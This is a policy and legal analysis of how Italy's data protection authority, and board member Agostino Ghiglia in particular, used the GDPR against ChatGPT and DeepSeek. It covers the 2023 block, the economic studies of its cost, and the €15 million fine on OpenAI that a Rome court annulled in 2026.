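# Agostino Ghiglia on data protection law as a means of regulating AI

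## Ghiglia's view and the legal argument behind it

Agostino Ghiglia is an Italian jurist and former member of parliament who has sat on the board of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, since July 2020. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, to temporarily stop using the data of people in Italy. The EU had no law specifically on artificial intelligence in force at the time, as its AI Act was still a draft. Ghiglia linked the speed of the order to the EU's delay in legislating. His remarks are a short, practical version of the broader argument that data protection law already regulates much of what AI companies do.

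The Garante decides as a board of four members, whom Parliament elects for a single seven-year term, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. According to IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members*, the Senate chose Ghiglia and Pasquale Stanzione, a legal scholar who became president, while the Chamber of Deputies chose Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, now vice-president, and Guido Scorza. Ghiglia's background is unusual for the job. 5G Italy's conference biography, *Agostino Ghiglia*, lists a law degree and a master's in health law, then journalism, then a series of companies in training, IT consultancy and blockchain.

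Ghiglia still held his seat on 14 July 2026, when he, Stanzione and Cerrina Feroni met to adopt the Garante's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on a draft decree about AI. Scorza had resigned around the start of that year. On 2 July, Stanzione was still asking Parliament to fill the vacancy, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026) puts the end of the board's term in 2027. All four members are listed at the head of the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision on OpenAI, so its reasoning is the board's and is poor evidence of Ghiglia's own views.

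### What Ghiglia has said

Ghiglia's fullest statement is a Reuters interview from May 2023. In Pollina and Mukherjee's *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban*, he describes a rather informal start to the ChatGPT case. He said board members often learn of possible breaches because they "simply explore digital tools and applications once they are available". They tried ChatGPT and "realised it was not compliant with EU data privacy rules".

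The view usually attributed to Ghiglia comes from the next two sentences of the article. In the first, the reporters write in their own words that new AI legislation will need years to come into force. The second is a quotation from Ghiglia: "That's why we decided to act swiftly with ChatGPT". The reporters were probably condensing something he had told them, since his "that" must refer to something, though it could also refer to the remark about non-compliance printed just before these sentences. Either way, his claim is the modest one that the board had a law it could use and did not wait for another. He did not tell Reuters that the GDPR is the best law for AI, or that it covers everything AI might do wrong.

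He also announced that the Garante would begin a wide review of generative and machine-learning applications available online and open new investigations where necessary. It was looking for three AI advisers. The Garante had 144 staff, most of them with a background in law, which was small for a review of that breadth and well below the numbers in France, Spain and Britain. Ghiglia had raised the problem before. According to a March 2021 headline on the Italian technology site Key4biz, he warned Parliament that the authority risked collapse for lack of staff. In December 2023 the board opened a survey, described in the Garante's *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, on what website operators could do against companies that copy personal data in bulk from their pages to train generative AI. This was narrower than the review Ghiglia had outlined, and it is unclear whether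 the board meant it as that review.

The rest of his record on AI is thin. For the years from 2021 to 2024 it consists mostly of headlines on Key4biz, without a written text behind them:

- In June 2021, twice, "no to mass surveillance": once at a webinar on AI and the EU's proposed regulation, once on facial recognition.
- In July 2022, a call to make technology more human rather than the reverse.
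- On 23 May 2023, word that a fact-finding survey on generative AI would come shortly.
- On 1 July 2024, in a video interview, the claim that "thanks to us" the AI Act regulates generative AI.

The subject of these headlines changes from cameras and surveillance before ChatGPT to generative models after it. But a headline gives a position without the reasons for it, and an editor has usually sharpened the wording.

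Ghiglia also commented in January 2025, when the board blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, he explained that the company's reply had made its position worse, and Dataconomy (2025) quotes him on people's right to consent based on what a company does with their data. In June 2026, according to il Giornale's *Privacy, Ghiglia (GPDP): “Studi professionali devono mappare circolazione dei dati”* (2026), he told a forum that professional firms must map how data circulate.

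### The argument, step by step

None of this spells out why a privacy law should have a hold on a language model. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Developers train models on text and images that contain personal data, and the models produce personal data in their answers. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its notion of "processing" takes in nearly everything one can do with such information, including collecting, storing, altering and disclosing it.
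2. Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there.
3. Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, meaning one of the six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh.
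4. People have rights against the controller, the company or body that decides why and how their data are used. They can demand information (Articles 13 to 15), correction (Article 16) and erasure (Article 17), and they can object (Article 21). The rights to erasure and objection have conditions attached.
5. The national supervisory authorities that enforce the GDPR can restrict or stop a use of data under Article 58(2)(f), for a time or for good. They can also impose fines. The ceiling is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal basis or people's rights. For most other breaches it is €10 million or 2%.

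If all five hold, Italy's data protection authority can set conditions for an AI developer in California under a law that does not mention AI.

Ghiglia himself says little of this, giving only the verdict on ChatGPT and the reason for haste. The general theory comes from Stanzione. In his first interview as president, which SaronnoNews (2023) reprinted just after the ChatGPT order, Stanzione warned against a law that forever chases technology. He saw the GDPR's technological neutrality as the remedy, because authorities can keep adapting a regulation that relies more on principles than on detailed rules. In a paper that Garante Privacy (2023) published in February, weeks before the order, Cerrina Feroni also wrote that the authority's role in AI includes protecting digital rights against automated uses of personal data.

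Stanzione's and Ghiglia's arguments are similar, but the AI Act affects them differently. If the GDPR is a stopgap, used because the proper law is late, the case for using it weakens as that law arrives. The AI Act's arrival changes much less if the GDPR is adaptable by design.

Ghiglia comes closest to the legal argument about companies outside the EU in the DeepSeek case. According to Madhyamam, he reported that the company denied being subject to Italian rules. The board rejected that position, and the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced an urgent order against the two Chinese companies behind the service. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule normally gives a company's cross-border cases to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. In 2023 OpenAI had only a representative in the EU, not an establishment, which gave the Italian authority more freedom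 and helped it act quickly. Il Foglio (2023) pointed out that each national authority could therefore follow Italy's example without coordinating with the others, though the writer hoped they would not, since a common problem seemed to call for a common answer.

Most of the dispute is over the premise about legal basis. A private company that copies a large part of the public web cannot ask everyone named there for consent and has no contract with them, so legitimate interest is its only realistic ground. Ghiglia's remark about consent fits people who use the product, but it applies poorly to the far larger number who appear in the training data and have never used it.

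An article in Bollettino ADAPT (2023) argued that legitimate interest fails too, because this ground presupposes that the use does people no harm, and ChatGPT does harm by producing some false output. This seems too quick, since Article 6 requires weighing the company's interest against people's rights, and the existence of some errors does not settle the outcome. It would also depend on how frequent and damaging the errors are, and on what the company does about them.

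The same article has a better point about people's rights. A search engine operator can isolate a given item and correct or remove it on request, which did not seem possible with ChatGPT. The board took a similar view in a decision of May 2024, noting that generative AI makes it hard for people to exercise their rights under Articles 13 to 22 effectively (Garante Privacy, 2024). To an authority, a product that cannot honour people's rights is in breach. Diurni and Riccio, in *ChatGPT*, took the Italian investigation and the political debate as evidence that existing rules were inadequate, and called for more flexible ones built around transparency, risk assessment and explainability. These readings can both be right, since a company may be in breach of a law that provides no workable remedy for the person who complained.

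The regulator's powers are less open to dispute. Amram (2023), in *Accountability, Transparency, and Fairness to Assess Generative AI Solutions*, traces the ChatGPT order to Article 58(2)(f), which expressly allows a ban on processing.

### Where the GDPR stops

Data protection law applies to AI only where personal data is involved, so everything above is limited to those cases. Lattanzi (2026), writing on how the two bodies of law interact, begins by limiting the discussion to AI systems and models whose design, development or use involves personal data.

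Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a named accountant, and it falsely answers that she went to prison for fraud. The answer is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. False statements count as personal data too, since a right to correction would otherwise be pointless. The GDPR's accuracy principle therefore applies, and the accountant can demand correction or erasure. If the chatbot's provider fails to respond properly, a data protection authority can act.

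If an engineer asks the same chatbot what load a footbridge can bear and the answer is 50% too high, the bridge may fall and kill people. The GDPR has no rule about this mistake because the figure relates to steel and concrete. The engineer's professional duties, building codes and liability law deal with it instead. The GDPR also has no standard for judging a model that gives bad chemistry advice or helps someone write malicious software, though the harm may be far worse than a slur on an accountant.

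A privacy authority can stop a general-purpose chatbot almost entirely, but it has to justify doing so by what happens to personal data. The chatbot that miscalculates the bridge also stores the engineer's account details and conversations, and its developer probably trained it on personal data. An order to stop those uses could take the whole service offline, including the bridge calculations. But the authority could not lawfully use a gap in a privacy notice as a pretext for policing engineering errors. The lawyers' guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) credits the OpenAI case only with showing that the GDPR can regulate "specific aspects" of generative AI.

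### The AI Act's timetable

How much the GDPR had to stand in for in 2023 depends on how far away the AI Act was.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes but no rules for general-purpose models |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, where national governments sit, agrees its position, which includes provisions on general-purpose AI |
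| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its order against ChatGPT |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for "foundation models" and specifically for generative AI |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
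| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's original date for most remaining duties, including many of those on high-risk systems |

The Reuters article was right about timing. The AI Act's first prohibitions applied almost two years after the order against ChatGPT, and its duties on general-purpose models applied 28 months after the order. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the board had waited for the AI Act, it would have had no rule to apply to a chatbot's developer in 2023 or 2024.

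The table gives less support to Ghiglia's headline of July 2024. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal days after he made the claim, on 12 July according to *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*. If the headline means that generative AI would have escaped the Act without the Garante, the order of events contradicts it. The Commission's first draft already required providers to design chatbots so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. The Council had written general-purpose AI into its text almost four months before the Italian order.

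The claim does better with the Parliament's version, whose duties for generative AI came eleven weeks after the order. An influence there is possible. But ChatGPT's sudden popularity is an obvious common cause, which would have put pressure on legislators and regulators alike. Stanzione himself leaned that way in February 2024. In his evidence to the Chamber of Deputies, Stanzione (2024), in *Memoria del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, put the worldwide political debate on AI down largely to the spread of generative systems and their capacity to simulate human reasoning. His own claim for the Garante, which Daily Compass reported from his annual address of July 2023, was about products: interventions such as the one on ChatGPT had steered the development of generative AI in a direction compatible with protecting people. That is easier to defend, since OpenAI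 did change its service after the order. ("Us" in the headline could also mean Europe's privacy authorities together, which would make Ghiglia's claim somewhat more plausible.)

Part of the gap of 2023 has since closed, though slowly in Italy. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana reported that Stanzione argued in July 2024 that the Garante should be the national authority for the AI Act because AI deeply affects fundamental rights. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave that role to two other agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity. Cappai (2025), in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, had looked for an arrangement that would keep the Garante as guardian of personal data without undermining the aims of the AI rules. The decree on the powers of the national authorities was still a draft when the Garante's board gave its opinion on it in July 2026.

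Another part of the gap will remain even if the timetable changes, because the AI Act was never meant to fill it. The Act mostly places duties on those who build and deploy systems. It gives the accountant in the example no right to have the false conviction corrected or erased, and its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact. The board has therefore continued to use the GDPR. The Garante's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026) lists conversational AI and deepfakes among the year's main fields of intervention.

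## The 2023 block of ChatGPT and the charge of heavy-handedness

### From the data breach to the return of the service

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the bug to an open-source library that the company used to fetch user information without querying its main database each time. According to TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details*, users could also see the first message of someone else's new conversation if both were online at the same time. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

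Ten days later Stanzione signed order no. 112 alone, under internal rules that let the Garante's president act for the board in an emergency. Scudiero (2023) explained in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that such an order lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month. The board confirmed this one on 8 April. The order gave no reason why the matter could not wait for a meeting. Ghiglia's account to Reuters explained why the board was interested in ChatGPT, but not why the matter was urgent at that time.

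The announcement, which AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported on 31 March, mentioned the breach. But the grounds for the order, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) later recounted, were about how ChatGPT worked on any ordinary day:

- OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data.
- It had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models.
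- Some of ChatGPT's answers about people were false, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own minimum was 13, and children could therefore get answers unsuited to their development.

All of this had been true since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The breach probably drew attention to OpenAI, but the order would have had the same basis without it.

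The order took effect immediately and gave OpenAI 20 days to report on what it had done. Some critics called it a block on the service, but Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected that it limited the use of data instead. She was right about the wording, but the difference is small in practice because ChatGPT cannot answer a user without processing that user's account details and messages. OpenAI cut off access from Italy on 31 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

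OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April. Over the next two days the company wrote that it would cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the board, with Ghiglia present, adopted order no. 114. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out nine measures, and the board agreed to suspend the limitation as soon as OpenAI had carried out the first seven. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

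### What the Garante demanded and what OpenAI changed

The right-hand column of the table is based on the Garante's announcement of 28 April. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* summarised the announcement for lawyers.

| Measure in order no. 114 | Deadline | Position on 28 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
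| 1. A notice telling users and non-users how training uses their data and what rights they have | 30 April | OpenAI published an information page for both groups |
| 2. A tool for objecting to the use of data that OpenAI got from third parties | 30 April | An online form, open to everyone in Europe |
| 3. A tool for correcting false personal data or, where that is technically impossible, erasing it | 30 April | Erasure only, as OpenAI said it could not make corrections |
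| 4. A link to the privacy notice before sign-up, and at the next login for existing users | 30 April | Links on the sign-up page and on a page greeting returning users |
| 5. Consent or legitimate interest, instead of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | OpenAI chose legitimate interest |
| 6. A tool for users to object to training on their own data | 30 April | A form that keeps a European user's conversations out of training |
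| 7. An age gate based on the age a user declares | 30 April | A button for existing users, a date of birth for new ones |
| 8. A plan for real age verification | 31 May, in operation from 30 September | Outstanding |
| 9. An information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Outstanding |

Most of the measures involved paperwork and web forms, which is why OpenAI could complete them in 17 days. The third, correcting inaccurate personal data, was harder. Sapienza (2023), in *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, explains that ChatGPT builds a sentence by predicting one word after another, and sometimes picks a less likely word so that its answers vary. Asked for a life of Napoleon, it might follow his name with "was born", "was" or "lived", each with a probability of a few per cent. The model holds no single sentence about Napoleon that an engineer could open and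 correct. The board had anticipated this problem, since order no. 114 allowed data to be erased if it could not be corrected.

The fifth measure made OpenAI change its legal basis only for training on its users' conversations. The order did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on data about everyone else, copied from the web, although this was the most far-reaching of the original complaints. Those people got a notice, a form for objecting and a way to ask for erasure. Somebody who has never used ChatGPT has little reason to look for a privacy notice on OpenAI's website, so the media campaign was perhaps the most useful measure for them. OpenAI had yet to run it when the service returned. The Garante left the question of legal basis to its investigation, which ended in the fine that a court annulled in 2026.

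### The criticisms

Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate within days, and the jurist Giusella Finocchiaro also doubted its proportionality. The GDPR sets that standard in Recital 129, under which an authority's measures should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and the authority should hear those affected before acting against them. In the Garante's defence, the order was temporary, and the board suspended it on conditions that a company of OpenAI's size could easily meet. The Garante had also issued a similar order against TikTok in early 2021, Scudiero recalls, and lifted it once the company had promised stronger age checks.

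But the conditions were easy to meet, which also supports the critics. If OpenAI could meet them in under three weeks, the Garante could have imposed them on 30 March with the same deadline and left the service running, under Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR, the power it used for order no. 114. Skipping the hearing requires an urgent danger, and the risk to children is the best candidate. Yet the board accepted a button as the remedy. According to a blog's apparent repost of a news report, *ChatGPT resumes service in Italy after adding privacy disclosures and controls* (2023), returning users clicked to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, which a 12-year-old could also do. If the danger to children had justified an emergency order, one would expect the board to have demanded more.

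Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, objects in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the Garante acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". He says regulators should base their policies on cost-benefit analysis and public input. His objection about elected officials is weak, because the GDPR requires supervisory authorities to be independent of them. He has a stronger case on affected parties, since the Garante heard OpenAI only after the order had taken effect and does not seem to have consulted Italian firms or users.

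Scudiero's preference for a common European answer points to a further objection, that one country should not act alone against a service that works the same way everywhere. The best reply is that the order also benefited the rest of Europe, because OpenAI offered its objection forms to everyone there. This was slightly unfair to Italians, who bore the inconvenience. The EU's privacy authorities set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT that same April.

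Luca Megale criticises the law itself. In an article listed by LUMSA, a university in Rome, he argues that the GDPR is out of date and that this prevents the Garante's measures from achieving their aims. He considers the proposed AI Act too rigid to solve the problem and wants a different approach to regulation. The third measure in the table supports his argument, because OpenAI said it could not make the corrections that the law requires. Most of the other measures weaken it, because notices, objection forms and a change of legal basis are ordinary GDPR remedies and OpenAI adopted them. Age verification would be difficult under any law. Scudiero points out that guessing which users are children may require AI and the monitoring of everyone's behaviour, which creates a new privacy problem.

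The last complaint is that blocking a tool holds back innovation. Salvini feared that Italy would "have a gap compared to all other European countries", in a Reuters quotation reproduced in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Many Italians seem to have agreed. *Unpopular Policies Ineffective Bans* (2024), an analysis of about 15,000 posts on X, found mostly negative views of the block, a feeling that Italian institutions were backward, and users helping one another get round the block. But people who post about a chatbot on X are a poor sample of a country, and an unpopular order can still work. The Garante wanted OpenAI to change its practices, which did not require stopping every determined user in Italy.

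### What the block cost

Two groups of economists tried to measure whether the block did economic harm. The best-known figure, a 50% fall in the output of Italian software developers, comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), whose paper *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* appeared while the block was still in force. Using data from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, they compared about 1,800 users in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, so that anything affecting all three equally would cancel out.

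"Output" here means the chance that a developer published a software release on a given day. Over the first two working days of the block, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity on the site did not fall, and releases were back to normal from the third working day.

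The same two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares four working days before the block (27 to 30 March) with four after it (3 to 6 April). They no longer find the large drop, or any significant change in Italian developers' overall output. The developers did resolve fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), as the chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

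Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain peaked two days into the block and then shrank. The rise in accepted changes remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the rise in output becomes doubtful. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's coding answers were often wrong in ways that beginners failed to notice, or that ChatGPT distracted them. Developers count as less experienced here if they opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, which is a crude measure because a veteran programmer may have joined late.

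Both versions also examine evasion by comparing Italy with the other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale than they otherwise would have been. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymising network, rose by about 9%. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of developers during the block, warns that such evasion dilutes the measured effect because some supposedly blocked users still had ChatGPT. It therefore also tests the first week alone.

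How much this matters depends on the question. To find out what ChatGPT was worth to developers, one has to worry about dilution. To find out what the *order* cost Italy, evasion is part of the answer, since a block that people can get round in an afternoon costs them less. Developers also kept GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. (Kreitmeir and Raschky add Google's Bard to the tools still available, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Bard reached Europe only in July.)

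Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices and found a much larger effect. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 from the rest of the EU and the UK by industry, size and profitability. They counted firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI. Between 31 March and 28 April, the exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than the comparison implied. Young and small firms also did worse, by around 7%. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

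The 9% partly reflects a gain abroad that Italy did not share. Among the matched foreign firms, the exposed ones beat the others by 4.7% over the same weeks. Within Italy, a portfolio of exposed firms trailed the rest by 5.5%. Even 5.5% is far too much to be the direct cost of four weeks without ChatGPT. If a firm is worth fifteen years of its profits, losing a whole month's profit should lower its value by about 0.6%. Either investors were pricing in something else, such as years of strict Italian regulation, or the exposed firms had a bad month for unrelated reasons. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. But one would also expect no recovery if the block had not caused the fall. They did try to rule out other causes. The result holds with British firms alone as the comparison, and exposed firms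 did not fall in the same way when Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's credit rating in August 2022.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing, because it compares people who follow the same Italian company from inside and outside Italy. The 2023 version covers 177 analysts and 112 firms, and finds that analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the analysts, and the 9% figure no longer appears in its abstract. It also reports that Italian analysts used less AI during the block, according to text-detection tools, and that forecasts became less accurate.

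A block of about four weeks can show how people cope with suddenly losing a tool that was then four months old. Some analysts did less work, some developers lost a little time, and many people looked for a VPN. It cannot show what a permanent ban would do, since firms would have had time to change suppliers or move work abroad. It also cannot show whether companies now launch products later in Italy for fear of the Garante, which would be the more serious harm to innovation. Neither group of economists tried to value the privacy that people gained, so even a precise estimate of the losses would not settle whether the order was worth it.

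### Whether a slower route would have worked

The law professor Theodore Christakis makes the strongest case for the 2023 order's benefits. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the court annulled the fine, he argues that the order forced OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. "Age verification" overstates the change, since users only had to click a button and enter a date of birth. The rest of his claim seems right, as OpenAI had offered ChatGPT in Europe for four months without making these changes.

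Christakis also describes a gentler method. In June 2024, after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta paused its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of posts to train its chatbot Grok, and by September X agreed to stop permanently. Nobody in Europe lost access to Facebook or X. But the Irish authority could ask Meta to delay training that had not yet begun, whereas OpenAI had already trained its model and put it on sale. Unlike OpenAI, Meta also had its European headquarters in Dublin and years of dealings with the regulator there.

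Ordinary investigations would have been far slower. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision on the launch period.

The realistic alternative was to issue order no. 114 without order no. 112, giving OpenAI the same list of measures and deadlines but threatening a fine instead of a shutdown. OpenAI would probably have complied with most of the measures, since they cost much less than the possible fine, but it might have taken until the summer and argued more over each one. If so, the block gained the Garante a few months at most. Whether that justified cutting off a whole country depends largely on how much harm one thinks ChatGPT was doing to people's privacy in the meantime.

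## The fine on OpenAI and the order against DeepSeek

The Garante's investigation of OpenAI outlasted the 2023 block by a year and a half. On 26 January 2024 the authority formally notified the company of the breaches it suspected. OpenAI defended itself in writing in March and at a hearing in April, and on 2 November the board fined the company €15 million in decision no. 755. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision in March 2026 because it thought Ireland should have handled the case. Between the fine and the annulment, the board blocked the chatbot DeepSeek, whose Chinese makers had no office in the EU.

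### What the Garante found

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which annulled the decision, lists five violations in its judgment. The right-hand column of the table gives OpenAI's response to each, mostly from the case history in Garante Privacy's decision.

| Violation | GDPR articles | OpenAI's response in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not notifying the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023 | 33 | Confirmed the breach publicly, after the press had reported it |
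| Not proving that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started | 5(2) and 6 | Named legitimate interest in April |
| Shortcomings in the privacy policy | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Published new notices in April |
| No system for verifying users' ages | 24 and 25(1) | Asked users to declare their age in April, and in September chose an outside company, Yoti, to check it |
| Not carrying out the information campaign in order no. 114 | 83(5)(e) | Ran newspaper notices in May, which the Garante rejected |

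On legal basis, the board faulted OpenAI only for failing to show that it had chosen one before it used the data. That criticism looks fair, since the first draft of OpenAI's data protection impact assessment dates from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. Like order no. 114, the finding leaves open whether legitimate interest can justify copying personal data from the web. The five violations do not include the complaint about ChatGPT's false answers, which was one of the grounds for the 2023 block.

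By the deadline of 15 May 2023, OpenAI had arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, bought space for the campaign in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*, and put up a web page. It had also proposed a video made jointly with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected that order no. 114 required OpenAI to agree all of this with it beforehand, and OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI then offered messages on television and radio. The Garante thought these plans fell below expectations and would probably not reach the intended public, and it refused to lend its logo. OpenAI later told the court that this part of the decision violated legal certainty. It had a point, because "expectations" is a vague standard for imposing a fine, but the order had plainly asked for radio and television as well as newspapers.

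The board therefore ordered a new six-month campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, in addition to the fine. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan, and the campaign had to start within 45 days of the Garante's approval. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante had never used this power before.

OpenAI told reporters that the fine was disproportionate, at nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period, and two of its ten grounds of appeal challenged the size or proportionality of the penalties. Theodore Christakis also had doubts, pointing out in the Cross-Border Data Forum article that €15 million was close to the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company notorious for mass surveillance, although he found the violations themselves hard to contest. Neither comparison settles whether the fine was proportionate. The GDPR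 ties its highest ceilings to worldwide turnover, so the same sum is a heavier penalty for a small company like Clearview, and Italian revenue is a poor measure of the harm to people who never used ChatGPT but whose data helped to train it.

### How the case left Italy

OpenAI never had to pay the fine. In March 2025 the court suspended it in return for a guarantee for the full amount. The appeal automatically suspended the campaign. A year later the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the decision on OpenAI's first ground of appeal, that the Garante had lost the right to decide.

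The one-stop-shop did not apply to OpenAI until it had an establishment in the EU. The GDPR has no express rule on what happens to a pending case when a company acquires such an establishment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities coordinate, addressed this in Opinion 8/2019, which the French and Swedish authorities had requested. In its view, the case passes to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already taken a final decision.

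OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's first order. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had formally opened its case by then but did not reach a decision for more than eight months afterwards.

The Garante argued that it kept competence over violations that were complete before that date. It had sent Ireland only the material on violations it regarded as continuing. Its best example is OpenAI's failure to notify a data breach. The deadline is normally 72 hours, so the failure was complete before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed.

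Colla rejected the distinction. The Garante had relied on a passage in which the EDPB wrote that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing violations. She took "mainly" to mean that the issue is more frequent in those cases, because a long violation is more likely to overlap with a company's move. A short violation, she argued, may also be the subject of a case that is still open. Her argument relies too heavily on one adverb, particularly as she herself describes the EDPB's opinion as soft law.

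Her practical argument is better. If competence depended on whether a violation was over, a court would have to examine the violation before knowing whether the authority had the right to decide on it. One investigation could also be split between two countries, as this one had been. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish. Colla added that other national authorities had passed their own OpenAI files to Ireland. The Garante also cited the principle that the law in force at the time of the conduct should apply, but she replied that only the facts had changed, not the law.

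She was less convincing when she cited two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, in which the Garante's power depended on the presence of a company or stable organisation in Italy. If that were a general requirement, the Garante could not have acted against OpenAI in 2023 or DeepSeek in 2025. Yet Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, when OpenAI had no such presence.

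The judgment names three exceptions that let an authority act although another one leads:

- The case concerns only an establishment in the authority's own country, or substantially affects people only there (Article 56(2)).
- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.
- The authority sees an urgent need to protect people's rights and takes provisional measures (Article 66).

None of them was enough to uphold the fine. Article 66 matters most for the future, because it would let the Garante impose a measure like its 2023 block on a company based in Dublin. But the article allows only provisional measures lasting up to three months, so it doesn't cover a fine for past conduct.

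Colla did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, so the Rome court did not rule on whether ChatGPT broke the GDPR or whether €15 million was too much. It made each side pay its own legal costs, partly because the questions were new. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. Unlike the Rome court, it confirmed the violations, but it objected that the regulator had not assessed negligence, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) recounts.

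### Whether anyone can still decide it

Christakis and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, criticize the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They think Colla dismissed the distinction that should decide the case. In their view, a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it doesn't cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. They argue that the judgment takes the case from Italy without showing how Ireland could acquire it. The same reasoning would also exclude the authorities of every other EU country where people used ChatGPT in its first months, so there might be no authority that could punish OpenAI for its conduct at the launch. They think the law is unsettled enough to justify referring a question to the EU's Court of Justice.

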